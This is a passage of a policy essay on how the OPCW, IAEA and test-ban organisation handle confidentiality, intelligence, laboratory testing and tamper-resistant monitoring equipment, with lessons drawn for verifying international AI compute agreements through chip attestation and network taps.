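The rules are much weaker when a government leaks. The government must help the Director-General resolve the matter and take legal action at home, and the Director-General can complain to the Executive Council. A dispute between a state and the OPCW goes to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of the organisation's five regions. The Commission takes no instructions from the secretariat. It tries mediation first and then issues a non-binding report, though two states in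 dispute with each other can agree beforehand to accept a binding decision. The OPCW says the Commission plays an essential part in maintaining trust in the system, but this seems overstated because the Commission can usually only make recommendations.

### The IAEA's rules

The IAEA's confidentiality rules appear in several texts. Under one of its standard safeguards documents, reproduced in IAEA (2026), staff may share confidential information only with the Director-General and with colleagues the Director-General has authorised because their work requires it. Comprehensive safeguards agreements also restrict what the agency may pass to other governments. The Additional Protocol requires a strict confidentiality regime, which the Board must approve and periodically review.

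Staff who break these rules face disciplinary measures, which can include dismissal. Under the IAEA's staff regulations, the Director-General decides whether to waive an employee's immunity, after consulting the Board where appropriate, and only the Board can waive the Director-General's immunity. The agency has no counterpart to the Confidentiality Commission, but a state that believes the agency has leaked its secrets can complain to the Board or use the arbitration clause in its safeguards agreement.

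None of this prevents leaks by governments, which receive the Director-General's reports on disputed countries. In September 2025 reporters obtained a confidential report on Iran's enriched uranium, according to Iran International's *IAEA sounds alarm on Iran’s near-weapons-grade uranium stockpile* (2025). Iran had already complained in 2021 that such disclosures had become routine, according to IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021). The leaks are weak evidence against the secretariat, because any official in dozens of capitals could have passed the reports on, but Iran's secrets are exposed whoever was responsible.

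The OPCW's Annex offers a partial remedy by requiring the secretariat, if necessary, to make an inspection report less sensitive before sending it to anyone except the inspected state. The IAEA could do more of this, but its Board needs enough detail to decide whether a state has broken its obligations.

### Intelligence from member states

Governments also give secretariats information about each other. The IAEA needs this information because a state with a secret weapons programme will leave it out of its declarations, as Iraq did before 1991. In February 1993 the agency's Board looked at American satellite pictures of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The agency's own samples had already shown that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong, so the pictures supported doubts the inspectors had formed independently.

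The government that supplies intelligence decides what to share and when, and it may forbid the secretariat to show the material to the accused state. If inspectors visit the site it named and other governments read the results, that government also learns whether its tip was right. The secretariat reveals this even if it never leaks, unless it also visits sites that nobody has named.

### The forged Niger documents

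In September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. The IAEA asked for the evidence but received it only after months of pleading, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*. American officials briefed the agency on 4 and 5 February 2003 and warned that they could not confirm the reports, according to a US Department of Justice document. That month the United States handed over about half a dozen letters and other messages, supposedly between officials in Niger and Iraq.

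Jacques Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq verification office, and his team needed only a few hours to see that the Niger letters were fake. One was dated October 2000 but bore the signature of Allele Habibou, who had stopped being Niger's foreign minister in 1989. CNN (2003) reported that its letterhead belonged to a military government of the 1980s and that the president's signature on another letter looked "childlike".

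The agency then questioned Iraq and Niger, which both denied any deal. Iraq described an official's trip to Niger in February 1999 that might have started the rumour. The agency also compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that the letters were not authentic. Outside experts agreed. ElBaradei reported this finding to the Security Council on 7 March 2003 in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Four days later, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted it.

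The agency could expose the forgery because it had copies of the letters in their original language and could compare them with records that neither Iraq nor the United States controlled. The CIA did not receive translations until 7 February, and it later said that errors of format and grammar in the originals were key clues. An inspector who had received only an English summary would probably have missed those errors.

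As early as October 2002, American officials had reason to doubt the letters about Iraq buying uranium from Niger, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. If they had shared the letters with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then, it could have exposed them as forgeries about four months earlier. The IAEA exposed them 13 days before the invasion, when the finding had little chance of changing the decision to invade.

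ElBaradei's report also examined the American government's claim that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could not settle this more difficult claim by looking for forgeries, because Iraq really had tried to buy the tubes. They studied design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed Iraqi staff. They traced the tubes' dimensions to measurements that Iraqi engineers had taken from a few imported rockets before 1987. With the help of centrifuge specialists, they concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. American investigators reached the same view after the invasion.

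### The documents on Iran's alleged weapons studies

In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA files that it said came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The files described a small uranium conversion line, tests of detonators and a new design for the payload section of the Shahab-3 missile. Other governments later supplied more information. Iran called the documents forgeries, though in 2008 it accepted that some details were accurate and said they concerned civilian or conventional military work.

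The governments that supplied the files restricted their use. The agency received much of the material only in electronic form and could not give Iran copies, which ElBaradei complained about to the Board. Iran therefore had to answer accusations without being able to examine the kind of details that had exposed the Niger letters as forgeries. But a government that lets the accused state study a stolen document may reveal who stole it, and that person could be killed.

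The agency also had no neutral archive to compare the files with, because the genuine records would have been in Iran. It checked whether the files were consistent with its own inspections, Iran's purchases abroad and interviews, including one with a foreign specialist who had worked there. In its 2011 report, the secretariat judged the information credible overall and noted that more than ten member states had contributed.

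Agreement among ten governments is weaker evidence than it appears, because intelligence services trade material and all ten may be repeating one source. ElBaradei received the Niger documents from several states, and they were all forgeries. The agency's own interviews and inspections were better evidence because the supplying governments could not have fabricated the results.

In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities took place later. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills, and it found no credible signs of such work after 2009. Its conclusion did not depend on every document being genuine.

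Physical samples can turn a hostile government's tip into much stronger evidence, because a forger can invent a document from abroad but would have to reach the site to plant uranium. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran, and in 2019 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors took samples there that contained particles of processed uranium. Iran International reported in 2025 that Iran says the site was an industrial waste depot and disputes the IAEA's explanation of the particles. Iran also accused the IAEA of using "fabricated documents" from Iran's enemies about another site, Varamin, where it denies having had a pilot uranium conversion plant.

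### Iran's accusation that the agency helped Israel

In the first half of June 2025 the IAEA and Iran accused each other of misusing confidential information. According to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, the agency told its members on 31 May that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi called this "bad" on 9 June. Iran called the accusation slanderous and unsubstantiated, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*.

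The next day, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, the Iranian news agency Fars cited an Iranian intelligence source who claimed that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel. The source also claimed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iran said the proof came from a large collection of secret Israeli documents it had obtained.

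Iranian media published a first batch of documents on 12 June. It included an alleged request for an "immediate meeting" between Grossi and Israel's envoy to the agency in May 2016, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025). Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, and a meeting between two ambassadors proves very little. The Israeli outlet Ynet, in *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, found that the batch was mostly the envoy's personal correspondence and that nothing in it appeared to concern Grossi directly. Ynet has its own bias, but neither outlet described an Iranian letter passed from the agency to Israel.

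Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to Grossi four times between that day and 22 June, accusing him of inaction and complicity. The letters, which appear in IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), do not repeat the charge of leaking, but they refer to an earlier letter of 11 June that may have. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency within weeks.

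On 9 June, Grossi said the Israeli documents seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research site that the agency inspects, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. He said this before the leak accusation appeared, so his remark does not answer it. The agency would have had difficulty answering the accusation fully, because it could not publish Iran's letters to show what it had done with them.

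Israel also had other ways to learn the scientists' names. In 2007 the Security Council published a sanctions list that included Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the best known of them, and mentioned that the IAEA had asked to interview him. Assassins killed him in 2020. Israel could have learned his name from the list without a leak. But the list also gives Iran a fair reason for concern, because any government that reads about an agency's request to interview a scientist learns that the scientist is important.

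### The 2018 attempt to break into the OPCW's network

Secrecy agreements do not stop outsiders from stealing data. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park next to the OPCW's headquarters. According to the Dutch government, the boot of their hired car held equipment for intercepting wireless traffic and login details. They had entered the country on diplomatic passports, and the Dutch sent them back to Russia the same day. Russia said they had been on a routine trip.

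The officers had a clear reason to be there. The day before, the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning, for which Britain blamed Russia. Its inspectors were also travelling to Syria, Russia's ally, to investigate the alleged chemical attack in Douma.

The secretariat escaped thanks to the intelligence services of two NATO members. This is uncomfortable for an organisation that must look neutral to Russia, and a host government willing to spy on the secretariat would not offer that protection. The rule that sensitive plans should stay at the inspected plant also helps, because hackers can't steal files from headquarters that were never sent there.

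### Secrecy as a shield for the secretariat

The same rules can hide the secretariat's own mistakes. The OPCW can restrict information whose release would harm the "credibility" of the Convention. It can also restrict records of internal decision-making if openness might make the organisation less effective. A Director-General could plausibly apply these rules to a disagreement among inspectors over how to interpret the evidence. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* notes that the rules also forbid employees to speak to the media, give talks or write about their work. So when staff dispute a finding, as some did over Douma, outsiders hear of it mainly through leaks, which may be selective.

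Outsiders can check a finding only if they can see the evidence for it. An Italian newspaper printed the Niger letters in July 2003, and any reader could then compare the dates and signatures. Outsiders could not see most of the files on Iran's weapons studies, so they tended to accept or reject the agency's conclusion depending on whether they trusted Amano.

A secretariat could publish more about its methods without exposing a source. For each important piece of intelligence, it could state whether it holds the original, what it compared the material with and whether the accused state has seen it. If a supplier refuses to let the accused state see anything, inspectors could still use the material as a lead and take samples at the location it identifies, but they should not base a finding on it alone. Some governments would share less under such a rule. Governments could also avoid much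 of the difficulty by giving inspectors locations to check and keeping the stolen documents to themselves.

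## Laboratories that analyse the samples

A secretariat depends on whoever analyses its samples, even though a physical sample is harder to forge than a letter. Most of the OPCW's designated laboratories belong to defence ministries or armed forces. The IAEA uses national laboratories alongside its own.

### From the site to the result

At the OPCW, the organisation's own laboratory or the inspectors divide each sample into portions. The host state keeps one, the secretariat holds some in reserve, and the rest go for analysis. Each container gets a numbered seal that shows tampering, and everyone who takes charge of it signs for it. This record, called the chain of custody, shows that nobody opened or swapped the sample between collection and analysis. It also protects inspectors from accusations of planting evidence.

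The OPCW's laboratory sends each analysing laboratory a set of coded containers holding the real sample, a blank and a control. The blank is clean soil, water or cloth of the same kind as the sample, so any agent found in it came from contamination. The control is the same clean material with a known chemical added. A laboratory that misses that chemical may have missed something in the real sample too. The codes are meant to keep the laboratory from knowing which container is which or where the sample came from.

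The laboratory extracts the chemicals, separates them and runs them through a mass spectrometer, which produces a characteristic pattern for each compound. Chemists compare the patterns with reference data, much of it from a database the OPCW maintains. According to Atas's slides on designated laboratories, the laboratory also puts an empty "method blank" through the same preparation to catch any contamination it has introduced itself.

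At least two designated laboratories analyse each sample separately and report to the secretariat, which checks the blanks and controls, compares the results and writes the finding. The secretariat also handles the sample before the laboratories receive it. If it contaminated a sample before dividing it, every laboratory would find the same wrong chemical, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A blank that had gone through the same handling should reveal the contamination.

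The OPCW does not publish which laboratories work on a case, and all of them sign confidentiality agreements, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. Secrecy makes it harder for an accused state to put pressure on a foreign laboratory. It does much less to protect a laboratory from its own government, which can ask the laboratory's staff what they have received.

### How a laboratory earns and loses its status

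Any laboratory in an OPCW member state can seek designation. It must be accredited under an international quality standard, usually ISO 17025, and pass the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which it has to identify chemicals added to samples. It must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and its last three grades must be at least two As and a B. In practice it can miss only one chemical across three tests.

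The latest test for environmental samples, such as soil and water, ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The samples contained seven chemicals, including a breakdown product of mustard gas and a by-product of making sarin. The results appear in OPCW (2026).

| Grade | What the laboratory did | Regular participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Identified all seven chemicals with enough supporting data | 12 |
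| B | Identified six with enough data | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 3 |
| D | Identified fewer than half | 2 |
| F | Failed outright, for instance by reporting a chemical that was not there | 0 |

The rules penalise false positives most heavily, because a false positive in a real case could lead to a false accusation. Under scoring rules that the OPCW adopted in 1997, a laboratory that reports even one fails the whole test. In a test described in OPCW (2022), three of about 20 regular participants reported chemicals that were not in the samples.

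A designated laboratory that does badly in a test may be suspended or lose its status, and either way the Director-General stops sending it real samples. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can take another test.

The secretariat runs the tests with help from two national laboratories, one to prepare the samples and one to evaluate the answers. In the latest test, a South Korean defence laboratory and a Spanish one did this. For a biomedical test in 2026, the OPCW assigned Britain's Porton Down to prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to evaluate the answers (OPCW, 2025). Pairing laboratories from rival states makes it harder for either to favour its allies.

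In March 2026 the network for environmental samples had 29 laboratories in 24 states, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). Four were suspended. Judging by their grades, these were the laboratories of Japan, Poland and Romania and one of India's two.

| Group | States (number of laboratories if more than one) | Total | Apparently suspended |
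| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NATO | Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) | 14 | 2 |
| American allies in Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Japan, South Korea (2) | 4 | 1 |
| Others | Brazil, China (2), India (2), Iran, Pakistan, Russia (2), Singapore, Switzerland | 11 | 1 |

No African laboratory is on the list, though laboratories from five African countries entered the latest test. Those from Nigeria and South Africa each got a B. A Moroccan police laboratory, in an unscored trial, identified all seven chemicals.

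A separate network analyses biomedical samples such as blood and urine. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) lists 18 laboratories in 14 states as of August 2024, and half of the laboratories were in NATO states. These laboratories need two As, or an A and a B, in their last two tests. A laboratory is suspended if it gets a single C or D, or two Bs in a row. India's laboratory got a C in 2024 and appears to have been the one under suspension.

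### The secretariats' own laboratories

The IAEA's safeguards laboratories are at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They measure uranium and plutonium in samples from declared facilities and examine swipes, the cloths that inspectors wipe over surfaces to pick up dust. About two dozen outside laboratories, most of them national, share the work, especially the search for single particles of uranium. The agency spent about €80 million modernising the Seibersdorf laboratories in the years up to 2015, much of it from voluntary contributions.

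The OPCW opened its Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague in 2023. The centre cost about €34 million, roughly two-fifths of the OPCW's annual budget, and governments paid for most of it voluntarily. The OPCW's laboratory there runs the proficiency tests and trains chemists. It is not a designated laboratory, so it can add an opinion but cannot replace the two outside analyses that the Convention requires.

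| | Secretariat's own laboratory | National laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Members must build, staff and re-equip it | Home governments pay for most of it |
| Capacity | One site and a small staff, so a fire or a cash crisis could stop the work | Many sites, which can share a sudden rise in work |
| Expertise | Strong on routine methods and quality control | Often deeper, because many do weapons or defence research |
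| Exposure to governments | Staff answer to the organisation, but depend on its budget and host state | Staff answer to a government that may have a stake in the result |

The government work that gives a laboratory its expertise often also casts doubt on its independence. One of Russia's two designated laboratories belongs to the institute that developed the Novichok nerve agents, according to Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who used to work there. Its staff probably know as much about these agents as anyone, but few governments outside Russia would accept their findings on a Novichok attack. *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025), published by Dstl, the British defence laboratory that runs Porton Down, describes Dstl's designated laboratory as a "critical UK sovereign capability". Porton Down identified the agent in the Salisbury poisoning for the British government before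 the OPCW did its own analysis. An AI verification body that relied on national AI security institutes to test models would face the same problem.

For the OPCW, an in-house laboratory is most useful for steps such as dividing samples and preparing controls, where the national laboratories would otherwise have to trust each other. Building one that could also replace those laboratories' knowledge of rare agents would cost far more. The IAEA has more reason to do routine analysis itself, since it receives hundreds of similar samples a year and can keep its equipment in regular use.

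### The Salisbury control sample

In Salisbury on 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Britain said the poison was a Novichok agent, blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently. OPCW inspectors collected their own samples, and the secretariat sent them to four designated laboratories. On 12 April the secretariat reported that the results confirmed Britain's identification.

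Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow had confidential information from one of the laboratories, the Swiss institute at Spiez. RFE/RL reported that he cited a Spiez report dated 27 March. He said Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, and a precursor, a chemical used to make it. According to PBS, he said BZ had been in the arsenals of the United States, Britain and other NATO countries, but that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. He acknowledged that Spiez had also found the Novichok agent, but he treated the mixture as suspicious.

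Spiez could not defend itself because its contract with the OPCW required confidentiality, according to its spokesman, Andreas Bucher. He said the laboratory could not "say or confirm or deny anything" (Arms Control Law, *Novichok between opinion and fact*, 2018). The OPCW had already refused a Russian request to name the laboratories.

Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, answered Lavrov on 18 April in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (OPCW, 2018). He said the BZ precursor, known as 3Q, came from a control sample that the OPCW's laboratory had prepared. Two of the four laboratories had correctly reported it, and the laboratories had identified no other chemical besides the Novichok agent. On this account, Lavrov had presented the result of a successful quality check as evidence about the attack.

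The explanation is convincing, because laboratories would be expected to find 3Q if the secretariat had put it into the controls, and two did. Üzümcü also said that the 12 April report reflected these findings. Any member state could ask for the full version, so governments could check whether the secretariat had recorded the 3Q before Lavrov raised it.

Outsiders saw only a summary, and the secretariat does not give even member states the laboratories' full reports, because those could reveal who did the work. To settle such a dispute faster, the secretariat could write down the contents of every control before sending the samples out and leave the sealed record with a third party, such as the Confidentiality Commission. If someone later claimed that a control was part of the evidence, the third party could open the record.

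Peter Wilson, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, called Lavrov's statement a breach of the Convention, because the organisation goes to "enormous lengths" to keep the laboratories' identities secret (CTV News, *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent*). How Russia got the information is not publicly known. The four Russian officers whom the Dutch stopped outside the OPCW on 13 April had train tickets to Switzerland, and the Dutch authorities believed Spiez was their next target. But Lavrov spoke the next day, so if Russia stole the report, it did so earlier or by another route.

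The control had another weakness. A dishonest laboratory that found 3Q in one container and a Novichok agent in others could probably guess which was the control, report it correctly and lie about the rest. The secretariat could make that harder by also spiking some containers with the suspected agent, but a careless mistake could then contaminate the real samples with that agent. A chemical unrelated to the case, such as 3Q, cannot contaminate the evidence in a misleading way.

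### How much agreement between laboratories proves

Suppose two laboratories each report a false positive for 1 per cent of clean samples. If their errors are independent, both will report a false positive for the same sample in one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Errors are not always independent, however, because laboratories may use the same reference data or learn the same flawed method. If each of two laboratories has an error rate p, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). With an error rate of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.0099, or about 0.21 per cent. This is about one sample in 480, roughly 21 times the figure for independent laboratories.

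This correlation matters most when real violations are rare. Suppose one sample in 100 contains a banned agent and the laboratories never miss it. When two independent laboratories both report the agent, they are wrong about 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, they are wrong about 17 per cent of the time.

Extra laboratories help little if they share a flaw. If the whole correlation comes from a common cause, such as a bad reference pattern that misleads every laboratory at once, four laboratories would all be wrong about 0.20 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than two. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong once in 100 million samples.

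Nobody has published a good estimate of the real correlation for chemical weapons laboratories, and the 0.2 is only an illustration. In the latest OPCW test, nine of the 25 regular participants (36 per cent) lost credit for the same chemical, N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, compared with an average of 13 per cent for the other six chemicals. All nine had found the compound but did not supply enough data to prove it. These were failures of documentation, not false positives, but they suggest that a difficult compound can cause many laboratories to fail at once.

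Political pressure can also produce correlated errors. Two laboratories whose governments are allies may face the same pressure over a case, and an accused state will suspect this even if it never happens. If the Director-General drew two of the 25 active environmental laboratories at random, both would be in NATO states 22 per cent of the time. Counting Australia and South Korea with the NATO states raises this to 35 per cent.

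The Director-General does not have to choose laboratories at random, and the secretariat may already spread the work among them. Under OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory can skip a year's tests if it has analysed real samples for the OPCW. The Belgian, French and German laboratories have an A for the latest test although they did not take part in it, so they had probably analysed real samples in 2025. The OPCW list has the same symbol beside their grades and beside earlier grades of Brazilian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories. If the symbol means the same thing each time, the OPCW has sent real samples to laboratories well beyond NATO. Careful readers could then partly work out which laboratories analyse real samples, which the OPCW tries to keep secret, but not which laboratory worked on which case.

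A firm rule would reassure an accused state more than a practice it has to infer. In every disputed case, at least one laboratory should come from outside the accuser's alliance, and none should come from the accuser or the accused. This need not lower quality, since Chinese, Iranian, Pakistani and Singaporean laboratories all received A grades in the latest test. The secretariat could announce that it had followed the rule without naming the laboratories.

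The rule would be hardest to apply to biomedical samples. In a dispute between Russia and a NATO state, excluding laboratories in Russia, NATO countries, Australia and South Korea, along with India's apparently suspended laboratory, would leave only those in China, Iran and Singapore on the 2024 list. NATO governments would probably distrust Iran's laboratory and perhaps China's.

A laboratory from a hostile bloc could also deny a true finding, and it would have a veto if the secretariat needed both laboratories to agree. Using three or four laboratories and publishing any disagreement would weaken the veto, but governments could then argue over which laboratory to believe. The secretariat would have to release enough of the controls and raw data to show which result was sound.

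## Trusting monitoring equipment that others built

Inspectors cannot stay at every site all year, so they leave cameras, seals and radiation detectors behind. The host controls the building where this equipment sits, and the host or its suppliers may have built the equipment. Inspectors need to know that each device reports true data and that nobody has altered it, while the host needs to know that it collects and sends only what the two sides agreed. Hosts have reason to worry, since American agents reportedly hid listening equipment in the relay that carried UNSCOM's camera pictures.

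Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls the inspector's checks authentication and the host's checks certification. The two conflict. Once a device has measured a secret object, the host will not let inspectors take the device away, because its memory may hold secrets. But if inspectors leave the device alone with the host, they can no longer be sure what is inside it. They therefore do most of their checking before the first measurement and rely on seals afterwards.

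### Authentication step by step

1. Engineers disclose the full design, including the source code, and keep the device simple enough for both sides to examine. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible.
2. Buyers order parts anonymously where they can, so that an adversary does not know which ones will end up in inspection equipment. They do the same for the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, because a doctored compiler can add a hidden function to clean code.
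3. Inspectors choose some finished devices at random and send them to a laboratory they trust. Specialists X-ray them, take them apart and compare them with a "golden copy", a reference unit from a trusted source. These devices never go into service.
4. Independent specialists, and experts from each side, look for ways to defeat the whole system as the inspectors will use it.
5. Inspectors keep the remaining devices in their custody until installation and then close them in tamper-indicating enclosures. Such an enclosure may not keep anyone out, but it shows that someone has broken in.
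6. The device signs its data. It uses a secret key to attach a code to each reading, and inspectors check the code to confirm which sensor took the reading, when it did so, and that nobody has changed the reading since.

Ordinary testing cannot replace dismantling a device, because the device may contain a hidden switch that lets an adversary make it work correctly during tests and report false results in use. A valid signature does not prove that a reading is accurate either, because a host who slips shielding between a sample and the detector gets a false reading with a genuine signature.

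To certify a device, the host checks it for radio signals, sounds and other emissions that could carry secrets out. Even the length of a measurement can reveal how strong a radiation source is, since stronger sources need less counting time. After these checks, the host lets only people it trusts be alone with the device.

### How many devices to take apart

Suppose a supplier has altered D of N devices and inspectors take apart n of them, chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one altered device is

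P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5 altered devices among 50, the chance that the first one chosen is sound is 45/50, the chance that the next is also sound is 44/49, and so on. Multiplying ten such fractions gives about 0.31, so inspectors who take apart 10 devices have a 69 per cent chance of picking an altered one.

| Devices | Altered | Taken apart | Chance of picking an altered one |
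| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 50 | 5 | 22 | 95% |
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 65% |

If a tenth of the devices have been altered, taking apart ten at random gives a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device when there are 50 in total, and a 65 per cent chance when there are 5,000. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every alteration it sees. If it misses half of them, the 69 per cent falls to 42 per cent.

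A supplier who alters only one device in 50 will usually avoid detection. Inspectors can limit the damage by also assigning the remaining devices to sites at random, so that the supplier cannot send the altered one to the site that matters.

### Equipment shared with the operator

The IAEA cannot always bring its own instruments. Large automated nuclear plants need expensive detectors built into the production areas, and safeguards agreements require the agency to use the state's accounting system and avoid needless duplication. The agency therefore shares some equipment with operators and national authorities.

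Tolk and Zendel describe the agency's rules as of 2009. The deputy director general for safeguards had to approve each arrangement. The agency kept the shared equipment under seal, the operator could access it only when agency staff were present, and only the agency could install software updates. The operator saw the readings only after declaring how much material it held, because an operator who saw them first could adjust its declaration to hide a small diversion within the margin of measurement error.

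The agency assumed that its adversary was a state that knew everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, could practise on its own copy of the equipment, and could replace a damaged enclosure with an exact counterfeit. Operators were often insulted by this and asked why the agency did not trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that trusting operators in this way would let them alter the data, and that only a directive from the Director-General could authorize such trust. A government that wanted looser checks would therefore have one more reason to put pressure on the Director-General.

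If the agency skips these precautions, they add, its only honest answer to whether anyone has tampered with its data is "I don't know".

### Information barriers for plutonium

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency verify nuclear material released from the two countries' weapons programmes (IAEA, 2001). Some of the plutonium was in forms that had secret details, which ordinary safeguards instruments would have revealed to inspectors.

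*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the solution, called an information barrier. This is a set of devices and procedures that keeps the measurements inside the system and releases only an agreed answer. The instruments showed the inspector only a yes or a no after checking whether an object contained plutonium, whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons material, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold.

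The design had no hard drives and kept secret data in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone broke into the system during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cut the power. The system also had an open mode, in which inspectors could study the raw data from unclassified material. The measuring instruments received no signal about which mode was on, so they should have behaved the same way in both. This makes it harder to build a hidden switch that changes the results only in secret mode, although such a switch could still respond to some feature of the radiation itself.

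American engineers built two prototypes. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, connected by a one-way link to reassure the inspector that the host could not use it to tamper. Calibration was harder because inspectors could not independently check reference samples from the secret stock. They had to use unclassified plutonium, which might be quite unlike the plutonium in the stock.

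Shea (2001) noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the parties had made no legal commitment to go ahead. By the autumn of 2002 new governments in Washington and Moscow had decided to end the project, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, says the project showed that the agency could verify even classified material without learning its secrets. That is a fair judgment of the engineering, and a further prototype was ready for demonstration in 2009. But neither country ever submitted classified weapons material to the system, so nobody knows how well it would have worked against a host trying to cheat.

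### The test-ban network

The test-ban organisation spreads the job of reading the data among its members. States host and operate the monitoring stations, and Australia has 21 facilities, the third most of any country, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. The stations sign their data before sending it to Vienna, so if a host altered a recording on the way, the signature would no longer match.

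Every member receives the raw data as well as the organisation's analysis, so a government that distrusts the secretariat can ask its own scientists to check that analysis. If the secretariat left out an awkward event, experts in many countries could notice. States without such experts still depend on the secretariat or on a friendly government.

Hosts can also stop sending data. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several Russian stations stopped transmitting, and Russia said that sending data was voluntary. The signatures could not prevent this, but every member could see that the data were missing.

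Sending monitoring data to every government works for seismic recordings and air samples because they contain few secrets. Records of what an AI data centre computes would reveal a company's models and its customers' requests, so companies would not agree to share them this way.

### Chips that report on themselves

Remote attestation lets a distant inspector check a computer without seeing everything on it. When the computer's chip starts, it computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the hardware. The inspector then compares the hash with the fingerprint of the approved software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes extending this so that chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model, and a limited version of this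 already exists.

The inspector has to trust whoever designed the chip and manages its keys. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that the protected areas of chips where such checks run are fast but depend on the vendor's honesty and competence. A few companies, led by NVIDIA, design most of the chips that train advanced models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. China would therefore be relying on keys managed by an American company subject to American law, and a single flaw could affect data centres worldwide.

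The security record is poor as well. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

An attestation certificate can show that a chip ran a declared job, but an operator could hide another job by deleting its certificate. A tamper-resistant counter on each chip could show inspectors that a certificate was missing, if they trusted the counter.

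Concentrated supply also has an advantage, because governments could introduce new security features by dealing with only a few firms. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this opportunity is shrinking, and cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

### Taps and meters outside the chip

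Inspectors could instead attach simpler devices of their own to the data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend precautions used in nuclear inspections, including open designs that both sides have vetted, tamper-evident enclosures and dismantling devices at random.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world, hashes the traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original records. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching records to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors. An altered record would not match its hash.

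A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, protects the host. It gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the device cannot secretly send them anything more.

Random sampling is more practical for records than for hardware. If an operator misreports one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record. Re-checking records takes computing time, while dismantling 3,200 H100 chips would destroy about $96 million of hardware.

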